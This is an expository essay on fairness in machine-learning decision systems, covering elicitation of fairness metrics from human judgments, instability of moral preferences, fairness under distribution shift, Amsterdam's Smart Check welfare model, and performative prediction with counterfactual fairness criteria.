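Metric elicitation, which *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced, asks people to compare whole classifiers. A person sees how many right and wrong decisions of each type two classifiers make, and picks the better one. The simplest version assumes that the person values a classifier by

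a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TP and TN are the shares of all cases that it correctly marks positive and negative. The only unknown is the weight a. The best classifier for this person marks a case positive whenever its probability of being positive is at least a, so finding the weight amounts to finding a threshold. A lender who thinks a default three times as bad as a missed good loan has a = 0.75, the threshold from the earlier example.

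The algorithm finds *a* by repeated halving. At each step, the person compares classifiers at five evenly spaced thresholds, each with its neighbour. The algorithm keeps the half of the range that contains the favourite, then repeats. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) shows that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can improve on that rate. The thesis also extends the approach to several groups, where the unknowns include how much accuracy a person would give up for less unfairness.

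*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested the simple version on ten people, using cancer diagnosis rather than fairness. Twenty comparisons per person were enough to estimate the weight *a* to within a few hundredths. The weights implied that a missed cancer was 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person. Each person then answered 15 more randomly chosen comparisons, and the fitted formula predicted 73 to 100 percent of their answers, with an average of 91 percent. None of the ten could state the ratio with full confidence when asked directly, which is a good reason to infer it from choices. But the study did not compare the method with a simpler one, and the 15 test questions used the same dataset as the first 20.

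### New pairs from the same source

Jung and colleagues' theorem is the clearest example of such a guarantee. It applies when the lender draws people independently from one population and asks the panel about random pairs of them. With enough people and pairs for the classifier's complexity, the average violation of the panel's constraints on those pairs will be close to the average on new pairs from the same population. A lender that measures an average violation of 0.02 can expect about 0.02 among new applicants from that population.

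The theorem gives no bound for applicants from anywhere else. It also gives no bound for any particular pair, because the average violation can be small even when a few are large. Ilvento's guarantee has the same two limits. With metric elicitation, a person's weights could in principle carry over to a new population, but only if the person weighs errors by that formula whatever the mix of cases. Ali and colleagues tested the formula on only one mix.

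### Two metrics that fit the same answers

Suppose the lender's old applicants were either permanent employees with a steady income or casual workers with neither a permanent contract nor a steady income. The panel judged two applicants similar if they belonged to the same group and different if they didn't. One metric that fits these judgments puts two applicants at distance 0 if they have the same type of contract and 1 if they don't. Another does the same with steadiness of income. If freelancers with a steady income but no permanent contract start to apply, the first metric treats them as similar to casual workers and the second as similar to employees.

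| Pair | Among the panel's pairs? | Distance by contract | Distance by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Two casual workers | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Employee and casual worker | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Employee and freelancer | No | 1 | 0 |
| Casual worker and freelancer | No | 0 | 1 |

Under the income metric, the lender must give a freelancer the same chance of a loan as an employee. Under the contract metric, it may approve every employee and refuse every freelancer, but it must treat freelancers like casual workers. Any weighted average of the two metrics fits the panel's answers equally well, so those answers allow any gap in approval chances between employees and freelancers from 0 to 100 percentage points, and more pairs from the old files would not narrow that range.

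Neither metric makes an error on pairs from the old population, so both pass the theorems' test. But if one in ten new applicants is such a freelancer, the metrics disagree on 18 percent of random pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The same problem can arise even if the features don't match perfectly in the old files. If one in a thousand old applicants had been such a freelancer, the metrics would have disagreed on only 0.2 percent of pairs, and a guarantee that tolerates errors on 1 percent would allow a metric that gets all of those pairs wrong.

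*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) used several methods to fit metrics to people's judgments of defendants. The methods predicted the ratings about equally well, but differed in how consistent they were with triplet comparisons on unseen data.

A simulation gives some idea of how precisely a realistic number of answers identifies a criterion. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) simulated a judge who uses a fixed list of rules to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. They fitted separate models to different batches of the judge's choices and compared the models on every possible pair of patients. The models agreed on only about 88 percent of pairs. Since the judge's rules never changed, all of the disagreement came from limited data and imperfect models.

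Judgments of similarity also leave open who should get the good outcome. A rule that approves exactly the people another rule rejects treats the same pairs alike. *Abstracting Fairness* (Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about a "fairness oracle", an imagined expert who accepts or rejects whole classifiers, each presented with a context such as a causal model of how the data arose. If the expert can tell only which people belong together, the answers reveal at most how to divide people into two sets, but not which set should be approved. With a more discerning expert, exhaustive questioning can recover every classifier the expert considers fair. But for 1,000 applicants there are 2 to the power of 1,000 possible yes-or-no classifiers, so this result does not show that anyone could collect enough answers in practice.

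### Goodman, Kripke and three replies

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colours for emeralds not examined by that date.

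Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies the problem to rules and meanings. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing about the person's past, including their thoughts and intentions, settles which rule they were following. For the lender, Goodman's puzzle is about how to infer the panel's standard for freelancers. Kripke's is more worrying, because if no member had ever thought about freelancers, the panel may have had no standard for an algorithm to discover.

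Preferring the simplest rule that fits the examples, as learning algorithms routinely do, rules out absurd candidates, such as a metric that compares incomes until 2027 and shoe sizes afterwards. It doesn't help us choose between contracts and incomes, because those two metrics are equally simple. Goodman also pointed out that simplicity depends on vocabulary, since "green" looks complicated to someone who grew up with "grue". His solution was to prefer terms that people have long used successfully in predictions, but that doesn't settle the choice either, because "permanent contract" and "steady income" both have that record in lending.

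Asking panel members for reasons is more useful here, because reasons leave fewer cases open than verdicts alone. A member who says two applicants are alike because "both have money coming in every month" has ruled out the contract metric in one sentence. Reasons don't remove all doubt, since Kripke's sceptic can still ask what "every month" means for someone paid by the season.

The lender can also ask more questions, and a single question about an employee and a freelancer would decide between the two metrics. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) designs such questions for features whose relevance is in dispute, such as race. People see two defendants who are very similar under a given metric but have very different risk scores, and say whether the difference is fair. If their answers contradict a metric with race significantly more often than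 one without it, race does not belong in the metric.

Someone first has to notice that features that occur together in the examples might not always do so. An algorithm can help by searching for questions on which the remaining candidate criteria give different answers, which is called active learning, provided that the pool of profiles includes freelancers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit depends on the algorithm's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

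I think the replies are strong enough for the lender's purposes, although they don't refute the sceptic.

Premise 2 requires only that the plausible metrics agree about the people who apply. A lender that keeps both metrics can check this for each new applicant and refer the freelancers, on whom the metrics disagree, to a human. It needs both because the best-fitting metric alone doesn't show that another was plausible.

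### Asking the same question twice

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has one fixed answer to each question. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose between two kidney patients in 60 scenarios. Six of these scenarios appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled. The main study analysed 52 people and described patients by five features, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list.

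When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, people gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time. In the three controversial scenarios, they gave a different answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. These rates understate how often a person's answers conflict between two sessions, because they compare each answer with that person's majority answer. Given the reported averages and spread, two random answers from the same person to the same controversial question would differ nearly one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people gave consistent answers to every repeated scenario. In a smaller study with simpler patient profiles, people departed from their usual answer in the controversial scenarios 5 to 10 percent of the time.

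Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same scenario 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. That is close to the 8 to 20 percent that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. All these participants judged hypothetical cases, and a panel of loan experts might be more consistent.

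Boerstler and colleagues found that people change their answers most often on close calls, which are also the cases that best narrow the choice between standards. Clear cases help an algorithm little, because almost every candidate standard gives the same answer. Pooling many people's answers doesn't always solve the problem. In one scenario, 52.9 percent of all choices favoured the same patient, a majority so small that it could reverse on another day. When the answers split evenly, the label depends on the rule for ties. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), in which ten annotators judged pairs of COMPAS defendants, counted an even split as "Not Similarly Situated".

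### Noise or a change of view

If people reverse their judgments because of noise, asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces the error. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give it at least twice in three tries about 95 percent of the time. But if the person has changed their mind, this procedure mixes answers based on a standard they no longer hold with answers based on their current one.

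Carelessness explains little of the inconsistency in people's answers. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, they changed it in fewer than 2 percent of the repeated scenarios. Participants also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. Keswani and colleagues found more reversals on difficult scenarios and among people who weighed more features, and conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for that, though, because the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person's values never change, also predicts more reversals on close calls. A person with stable values may also give different answers because they are indifferent between two patients.

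Timing is better evidence of a real shift, because a shift should make disagreement grow with the time between sessions, while pure noise should not. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and found that agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Among the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, a model trained on one session also became steadily worse at predicting later choices in three of four comparisons. Some people's standards, or at least their ways of answering, therefore changed within two weeks, a much shorter period than the decades over which a society's standards change.

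Even a steady shift in answers may not reflect a change of moral view. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to distinguish these explanations. A lender that has only its panel's verdicts can't tell whether to average the sessions or keep only the last.

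## When the population changes after training

Premise 3 is that new applicants resemble the people in the old files. It can fail even if the labels are sound and the lender has found the right criterion, because group fairness measures depend on who applies as well as on the rule. After a factory closes or a bank takes its model into a new region, rates that were equal in the old files may no longer be. A lender's own decisions can also change its applicants, but this premise concerns changes that would have happened without the system.

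### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution of features, group and label has changed. Here, P_old denotes the distribution for the old files and P_new the distribution for the new applicants.

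Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with the same features repay as often as before:

P_new(X | G) ≠ P_old(X | G), while P_new(Y | X, G) = P_old(Y | X, G)

Under label shift, the base rate changes, but repayers still look like the old repayers and defaulters like the old defaulters. A disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms is a typical case:

P_new(Y | G) ≠ P_old(Y | G), while P_new(X | Y, G) = P_old(X | Y, G)

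Under concept shift, people with the same features repay more or less often than before. In its pure form, the mix of features stays the same:

P_new(Y | X, G) ≠ P_old(Y | X, G), while P_new(X | G) = P_old(X | G)

If the labels are judgments rather than outcomes, a concept shift can also mean that people have adopted a new standard. Demographic shift, a change in the relative size of the groups, does not by itself affect the four group criteria, because they compare rates calculated separately for each group.

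### How a fixed threshold becomes unequal

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.75. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are strong, with a score of 0.8, and 500 are weak, with a score of 0.2. The scores are accurate, so 400 strong and 100 weak applicants in each group would repay. The lender approves all the strong applicants and none of the weak ones, so it approves 400 of the 500 in each group who would repay, a true positive rate of 80 percent.

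Group B's repayment rate then falls from 50 to 32 percent, while group A and the threshold stay the same. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Covariate shift: 300 of B's strong applicants lose steady jobs and become weak ones. Strong and weak applicants repay as often as before.
- Label shift: fewer people in B would repay, but 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters still look strong.
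- Concept shift: B's applications look exactly as they did, but only 44 percent of the strong applicants now repay, perhaps because their rents have risen.

| | A, unchanged | B, covariate shift | B, label shift | B, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Approved | 500 | 200 | 392 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 160 | 256 | 220 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 80% | 69% |
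| False positive rate | 20% | 6% | 20% | 41% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 65% | 44% |

The covariate shift lowers B's true positive rate to 50 percent, because half of the people in B who would repay now have weak applications. The lender has changed nothing and its scores are still accurate, but it no longer satisfies equal opportunity. It still satisfies predictive parity. After the label shift, equalized odds holds and predictive parity fails. After the concept shift both fail, but the lender still approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. A lender that knows only that B's repayment rate has fallen to 32 percent therefore can't tell which criteria it now violates.

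### Evidence from states, years and hospital wards

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census surveys to test whether fairness carries over to new places and later years. In one task, they trained a model on data from one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, adjusted its thresholds to achieve demographic parity between racial groups there, and applied it to the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap between groups both varied substantially, and a model that met the criterion in its training state could violate it in another. Results changed much less over time. Nationwide models trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but the gap between groups hardly changed, with or without a fairness adjustment.

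The years 2014 to 2018 were a mild test because the American economy grew steadily, and a national average can hide local changes. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, used the same surveys but trained a separate model for each state, with sex as the group. They found that reusing a state's 2014 model in 2018 could widen the gap as well as reduce accuracy. In their tests, states differed more in their features than in their labels, but over time the labels changed more. That may help explain the stable national figures. If incomes rise in every group, the share of each group predicted to be high earners can rise without changing the gap.

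Results from medical data are less reassuring. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from about 12,000 American cases. On new American cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common than among American patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for patients with the same condition. This combination is called a compound shift.

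Their other example comes from a single hospital in Boston. A model trained on patients in general intensive care units predicted who would stay longer than three days, and the researchers then applied it to the cardiac units. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both places, though the disadvantaged groups were not always the same. When the researchers adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units, the accuracy gap there fell to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the adjustment made the model less fair than it would have been without any correction. The accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points, and the violation of equalized odds roughly tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16.

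In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) asked whether any standard fairness method avoids this problem. They compared seven methods on five datasets using ten fairness measures, and none stayed fair across all the datasets and measures. Rankings also changed over time. In records from an Australian university course, one version of the model was the least fair by demographic parity before the Covid pandemic and the fairest in 2020.

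The size of the shift did not reliably predict how unfair the model became. In another course, the difference in drift between citizens and non-citizens was larger in 2020 than just before the pandemic, but the violation of equalized odds was smaller. One reason is that a shift changes a fixed rule's decisions only if it moves people across the threshold. If 300 applicants drop from a score of 0.95 to 0.8, the data change a great deal but the lender still approves all of them. However, Deho and colleagues found that unfairness tended to be greater where the most important features had drifted strongly and by different amounts in each group.

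Some of their reversals may be due to chance, because each course had fewer than 1,500 students over six years. They also assumed pure covariate shift without testing it. During the pandemic, the link between logging in to a course website and passing the course could easily have changed too. In two of the other datasets, which had no dates, they created the drift artificially.

### Guarantees when the shift is limited

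Chen and colleagues worked out how unfair a fixed rule can become if the shift stays within a known limit. A pure label shift cannot affect equalized odds at all. The rule looks only at features and perhaps group, and repayers in each group have the same mix of features as before, so the lender approves the same share of them. The same is true of defaulters. Demographic parity can change, but only by a limited amount:

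new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g B_g × |TPR_g − FPR_g|

The gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates, and B_g is the most by which group g's base rate can change. In the lender's label shift, only B's base rate changes, by 0.18, and the difference between B's true and false positive rates is 0.6. The gap can therefore reach at most 0.108, or 10.8 points, and it does so when approvals in B fall from 500 to 392. The formula also shows that accuracy has a drawback, because the better a rule separates repayers from defaulters, the more its approval rates change when the share of repayers changes.

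For covariate shift, the limit on demographic parity is

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g √(β_g(1 − β_g) × Var(ω_g))

where β_g is the old approval rate in group g, and ω_g(x) = P_new(x | g)/P_old(x | g) measures how much more common the features x have become. In the lender's covariate shift, ω is 0.4 for strong applicants in B (20 percent of the group instead of 50) and 1.6 for weak ones, so its variance is 0.36. With an old approval rate of one half, the gap can grow to √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.3, and it does, since the lender now approves 50 percent of A and 20 percent of B.

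These limits are exact here because only one group changes and there are only two kinds of application. If both groups' approval rates had fallen together, the formulas would have greatly overstated the gap, because they add the two changes instead of letting them cancel. On the census data, the label-shift formula overestimated the change between 2014 and 2018 but gave the right order of magnitude. The covariate formula, applied across states, was useful only for some thresholds.

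A lender can use either formula only if it knows which type of shift to expect and how large it could be. Neither formula covers concept shift, and Chen and colleagues warn that the two cannot simply be combined to cover a compound shift. This is a serious restriction because both medical examples involved compound shifts, and Barrainkua and colleagues believe that most real shifts are compound.

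### Monitoring with and without new labels

A lender that can't predict the shift can look for it while the system is in use. The lender sees new applications immediately but has to wait years to observe repayment, so detecting the shift early depends largely on how much it can learn from applications that don't yet have repayment labels.

Applications and decisions are enough to check demographic parity and to measure changes in the features. Deho and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They treat 0.1 as significant drift, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. At that threshold, a monitor would detect the lender's covariate shift, which moves group B's applications by about 0.27, but not the label shift, which moves them by about 0.09. A lower threshold would detect both, but the monitor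 still couldn't reliably distinguish them. If 392 of B's 1,000 applicants are strong, a label shift would leave the true positive rate at 80 percent, whereas a covariate shift would reduce it to 72 percent. The concept shift doesn't change the applications or approvals at all, so no monitor could detect it without labels.

The same limit applies to methods for repairing a model. *Preserving Fairness in AI Under Domain Shift* (Stan and Rostami, 2024) presents an algorithm that adapts a fair model to new conditions using only unlabelled data. The algorithm can respond to a change in the applications, but it cannot detect a change in repayment that leaves the applications the same.

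With new labels, the lender can calculate the error rates directly and investigate the cause of a change. Schrouff and colleagues start from a diagram of which variables influence which, then test each variable for a difference between old and new data after adjusting for its causes. Small samples make these comparisons less reliable. If both groups' true positive rates are really 80 percent and the lender observes 100 repayers from each, chance will quite often produce a gap of at least 5 points and occasionally one of at least 11. With 1,000 repayers from each group, a gap above 3.5 points would be unusual. The lender also doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

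*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that updates its estimate after every decision and includes a margin of error. In the paper's lending example, it tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. It needs each applicant's group, score, decision and repayment, but no knowledge of how the bank decides, so an outside watchdog could run it. It also needs a "change function" that specifies how each event alters the average. If a repayment raises one person's score by a point, it raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N. This makes the monitor well suited to changes caused by lending. A recession that lowers everyone's score between two loans would violate the assumption that the change function captures how the average changes, and the margin of error would no longer be reliable. The researchers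 tested the monitor on simulations, in which this assumption held.

Retraining after an alarm may not restore both accuracy and fairness. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, simulated 2,000 loan applicants in a population where age and income were at first unrelated and later became linked. The model trained before the change lost both accuracy and fairness between age groups. Retraining it for either accuracy or fairness made the other worse.

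### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to follow most of the available advice. Its Smart Check model was supposed to select which welfare applications to investigate, a task caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher proportion of them justified, and less bias. The case is so well documented because the city gave journalists the model's code and summary results.

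Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff could interpret subjectively. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the training files were unlike ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened.

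The city chose an equal "false positive share" as its fairness criterion, meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of all applicants in each group. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The model was biased against Dutch applicants by another criterion, the share of flags that were mistaken, which was 40 percent for Dutch applicants and 33 percent for non-Dutch ones.

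The city then reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more to those who were not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This nearly equalised the false positive shares by nationality. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. In internal tests, the new model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

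The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed the project from the start. The city presented its plan to the council in autumn 2021 and removed some features, including age, after the council criticized it. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead despite this objection, which would have applied even to a model with equal error rates.

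In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot that lasted about three months (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and its bias had changed direction.

| Who made the selection | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
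|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

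### Why the bias changed direction

It is tempting to treat Smart Check as a plain case of premise 3 failing, but several things had changed besides the applicants.

Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, since it was designed to make the model flag fewer non-Western and more Western applicants. It is a poor explanation for why the bias shifted from men to women, because the city did not reweight by sex and the reweighted model was still biased against men before the pilot.

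Chance is a more serious possibility. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants. Women's 22 percent higher risk would then mean rates of about 16.5 percent for women and 13.5 percent for men, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If the overall rate were 30 percent, chance would produce the same relative difference only about one time in a hundred. Lighthouse Reports describes the difference between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, which makes chance a less likely explanation there.

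The unusual training files help explain why the model flagged so many people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have fixed by raising it. But the model had learned from the same kind of files before the earlier test, so the files don't explain why the two tests disagreed. To explain that, the applicants would have to have changed between 2021–22 and 2023. This is plausible, since the earlier period fell during the pandemic, but the journalists received only totals for each group, which aren't enough to tell whether applicants' features had changed.

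The labels are just as doubtful, because a false positive is a flagged applicant in whom an investigator found nothing wrong. If investigators' judgments changed, the measured bias would change even if the model and the applicants stayed the same. The checks in the pilot had consequences for applicants, unlike the earlier ones. Like the caseworkers' own selections, the pilot produced more mistaken flags on women and Dutch nationals. This pattern would appear in both cases if investigators were quicker to clear these applicants, but also if the applicants really were flagged too often.

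To separate these explanations, the city could have asked one team of investigators to judge a random sample of applications from each period, without telling them which ones the model had flagged. Running both versions of the model on those samples would then have shown how much of the reversal came from the reweighting and how much from the change in applicants.

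## When decisions change the outcomes used to measure fairness

Premise 4 is that using the system changes nothing that matters to the criterion. This can fail for outcomes even if the same people apply as before. A lender, hospital or job centre introduces a system to make different decisions, and those decisions affect whether people repay, recover or find work. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all depend on these outcomes, so a system can stop satisfying these criteria when the outcomes change.

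### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performativity.

Performativity can make a prediction come true or stop it from coming true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The first prediction looks right in the hospital's records and the second looks wrong, even though the second helped the patient.

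Perdomo and colleagues describe these effects with a "distribution map", written 𝒟(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is used. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies the narrower case in which predictions change people's outcomes but not their features.

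### The same people with different decisions

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this narrower case is enough to make a fairness criterion fail. So far, the lender's prediction has also been its decision. Here, a loan officer may treat the prediction as advice, so let Ŷ be the prediction and D the decision, with D = 1 for a loan and D = 0 for a refusal.

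Every applicant has two potential outcomes. Y⁰ is what would happen without the loan and Y¹ is what would happen with it. The files record only one of them:

Y = (1 − D) × Y⁰ + D × Y¹

Take all the people in one group who have the same features, and suppose that a share π of them get the loan. Let μ₀ be the share who would have a good outcome without the loan and μ₁ the share who would have one with it. If the officers know nothing else that bears on the outcome, the share of good outcomes in the files is

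P(Y = 1 | X, G) = (1 − π) × μ₀ + π × μ₁

Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the applicants and both of their potential outcomes stay the same after deployment, which fixes μ₀ and μ₁. π changes as soon as the officers act on the predictions. This causes a concept shift, because the recorded outcomes change with π unless the loan makes no difference (μ₀ = μ₁).

The effect on each fairness criterion depends on whether it uses outcomes. Demographic parity compares only each group's share of positive predictions, which stays the same because the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Predictive values change with π because they average the recorded outcomes among people with the same prediction. True and false positive rates also change, because π changes which people have the outcome.

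### Loans and home ownership

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with loan applicants, where the outcome is whether they become homeowners. In group A, 80 percent of applicants have a high income, compared with 60 percent in group B. Without a loan, 30 percent of low-income and 80 percent of high-income applicants would become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by ten. For low-income applicants, the odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7, a chance of 81 percent. For high-income applicants, the chance rises to 98 percent.

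Before the system arrives, officers approve 30 percent of low-income and 80 percent of high-income applicants in both groups. The share of low-income applicants who become homeowners is therefore

0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.45

and the same calculation for high-income applicants gives 0.94. A system trained on these files predicts that people with high incomes will own a home and people with low incomes won't. Its negative predictions are right 55 percent of the time in both groups (the negative predictive value), and its positive ones 94 percent of the time.

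The officers then start to approve more of the low-income applicants in group B, perhaps as affirmative action, and their approval rate rises from 30 to 90 percent. Now 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.76 of them become homeowners, and the negative predictive value in group B falls to 24 percent. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the figures are:

| | Group A, before and after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
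|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to own a home | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Approved for a loan | 700 | 600 | 840 |
| Become homeowners | 843 | 746 | 868 |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Negative predictive value | 55% | 55% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 89% | 76% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 14% | 27% |

An auditor would report that the system used to be equally reliable for both groups and is now much less reliable for group B. The auditor would be right, but the predictions fail because the loans worked, and over 120 more people in group B own a home. The gap in true positive rates has widened, while the gap in false positive rates has almost closed. Group B's approval rate has gone from 10 points below group A's to 14 points above, so demographic parity holds for the predictions but not for the officers' decisions.

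The second example in the paper uses a worthless predictor, based on a feature unrelated to income, loans or homes. It gives 31 percent of people a positive prediction regardless of outcome, so it satisfies equalized odds. If the officers respond by approving everyone in group B who has a positive prediction, the predictor becomes more accurate in that group, but only because the approvals make its predictions come true. Its true positive rate in group B rises to 35 percent and its false positive rate falls to 14 percent, while both stay at 31 percent in group A.

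Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, cite Mishler and Dalmasso's work as showing that a system that satisfies such criteria in training must violate them after deployment, but Mishler and Dalmasso prove only that it may violate them. For example, if the officers had raised approvals to 90 percent for low-income applicants in both groups, the negative predictive value would have fallen to 24 percent in both, and predictive parity would still hold.

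### Criteria based on what would have happened

Mishler and Dalmasso's remedy is to define fairness by potential outcomes, an approach they take from Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. The recorded outcome Y gives way to the outcome under one fixed decision, usually the decision not to intervene. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires

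P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Coston and colleagues give the example of a school that uses a model to predict who will fail an exam. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without help. The model flags exactly those 80 students. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only the 40 boys receive it, and they all pass. In the school's records, the model appears to have wrongly flagged 40 of the 100 boys who passed and none of the 60 girls who passed. It therefore looks biased against boys, even though it correctly predicted how every student would have done without tutoring.

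Decisions don't affect Y⁰, so a model that meets this kind of criterion before deployment still meets it afterwards, as long as the people and their potential outcomes stay the same. In the home-loan example, 70 percent of low-income applicants in each group would not own a home without a loan, however many loans the officers approve. For ordinary credit, the natural choice is the outcome if the lender approves. The "would repay" figures in the earlier lending examples already describe this outcome.

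Coston and colleagues applied the idea to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether someone called about the child again within six months. A standard model learns from what happened after the staff's decisions, so it underestimates the risk to children whom an investigation helped. The researchers trained a second model only on calls that staff had not investigated. If each model had selected half of the calls, the standard one would have identified just over half of the children whom social workers later placed outside the home, and the second would have identified 73 percent.

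The standard model looked better, however, when judged by recorded outcomes. The second model seemed poorly calibrated by race because staff had investigated more of the calls about Black families, which reduced the risk in more of those cases. Once the researchers adjusted for the investigations, it was well calibrated for both races. They also prove that parity in recorded outcomes implies parity in counterfactual outcomes only under a balance condition that would rarely hold except by coincidence. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) describes how to adjust an existing model's predictions so that they approximately satisfy counterfactual equalized odds.

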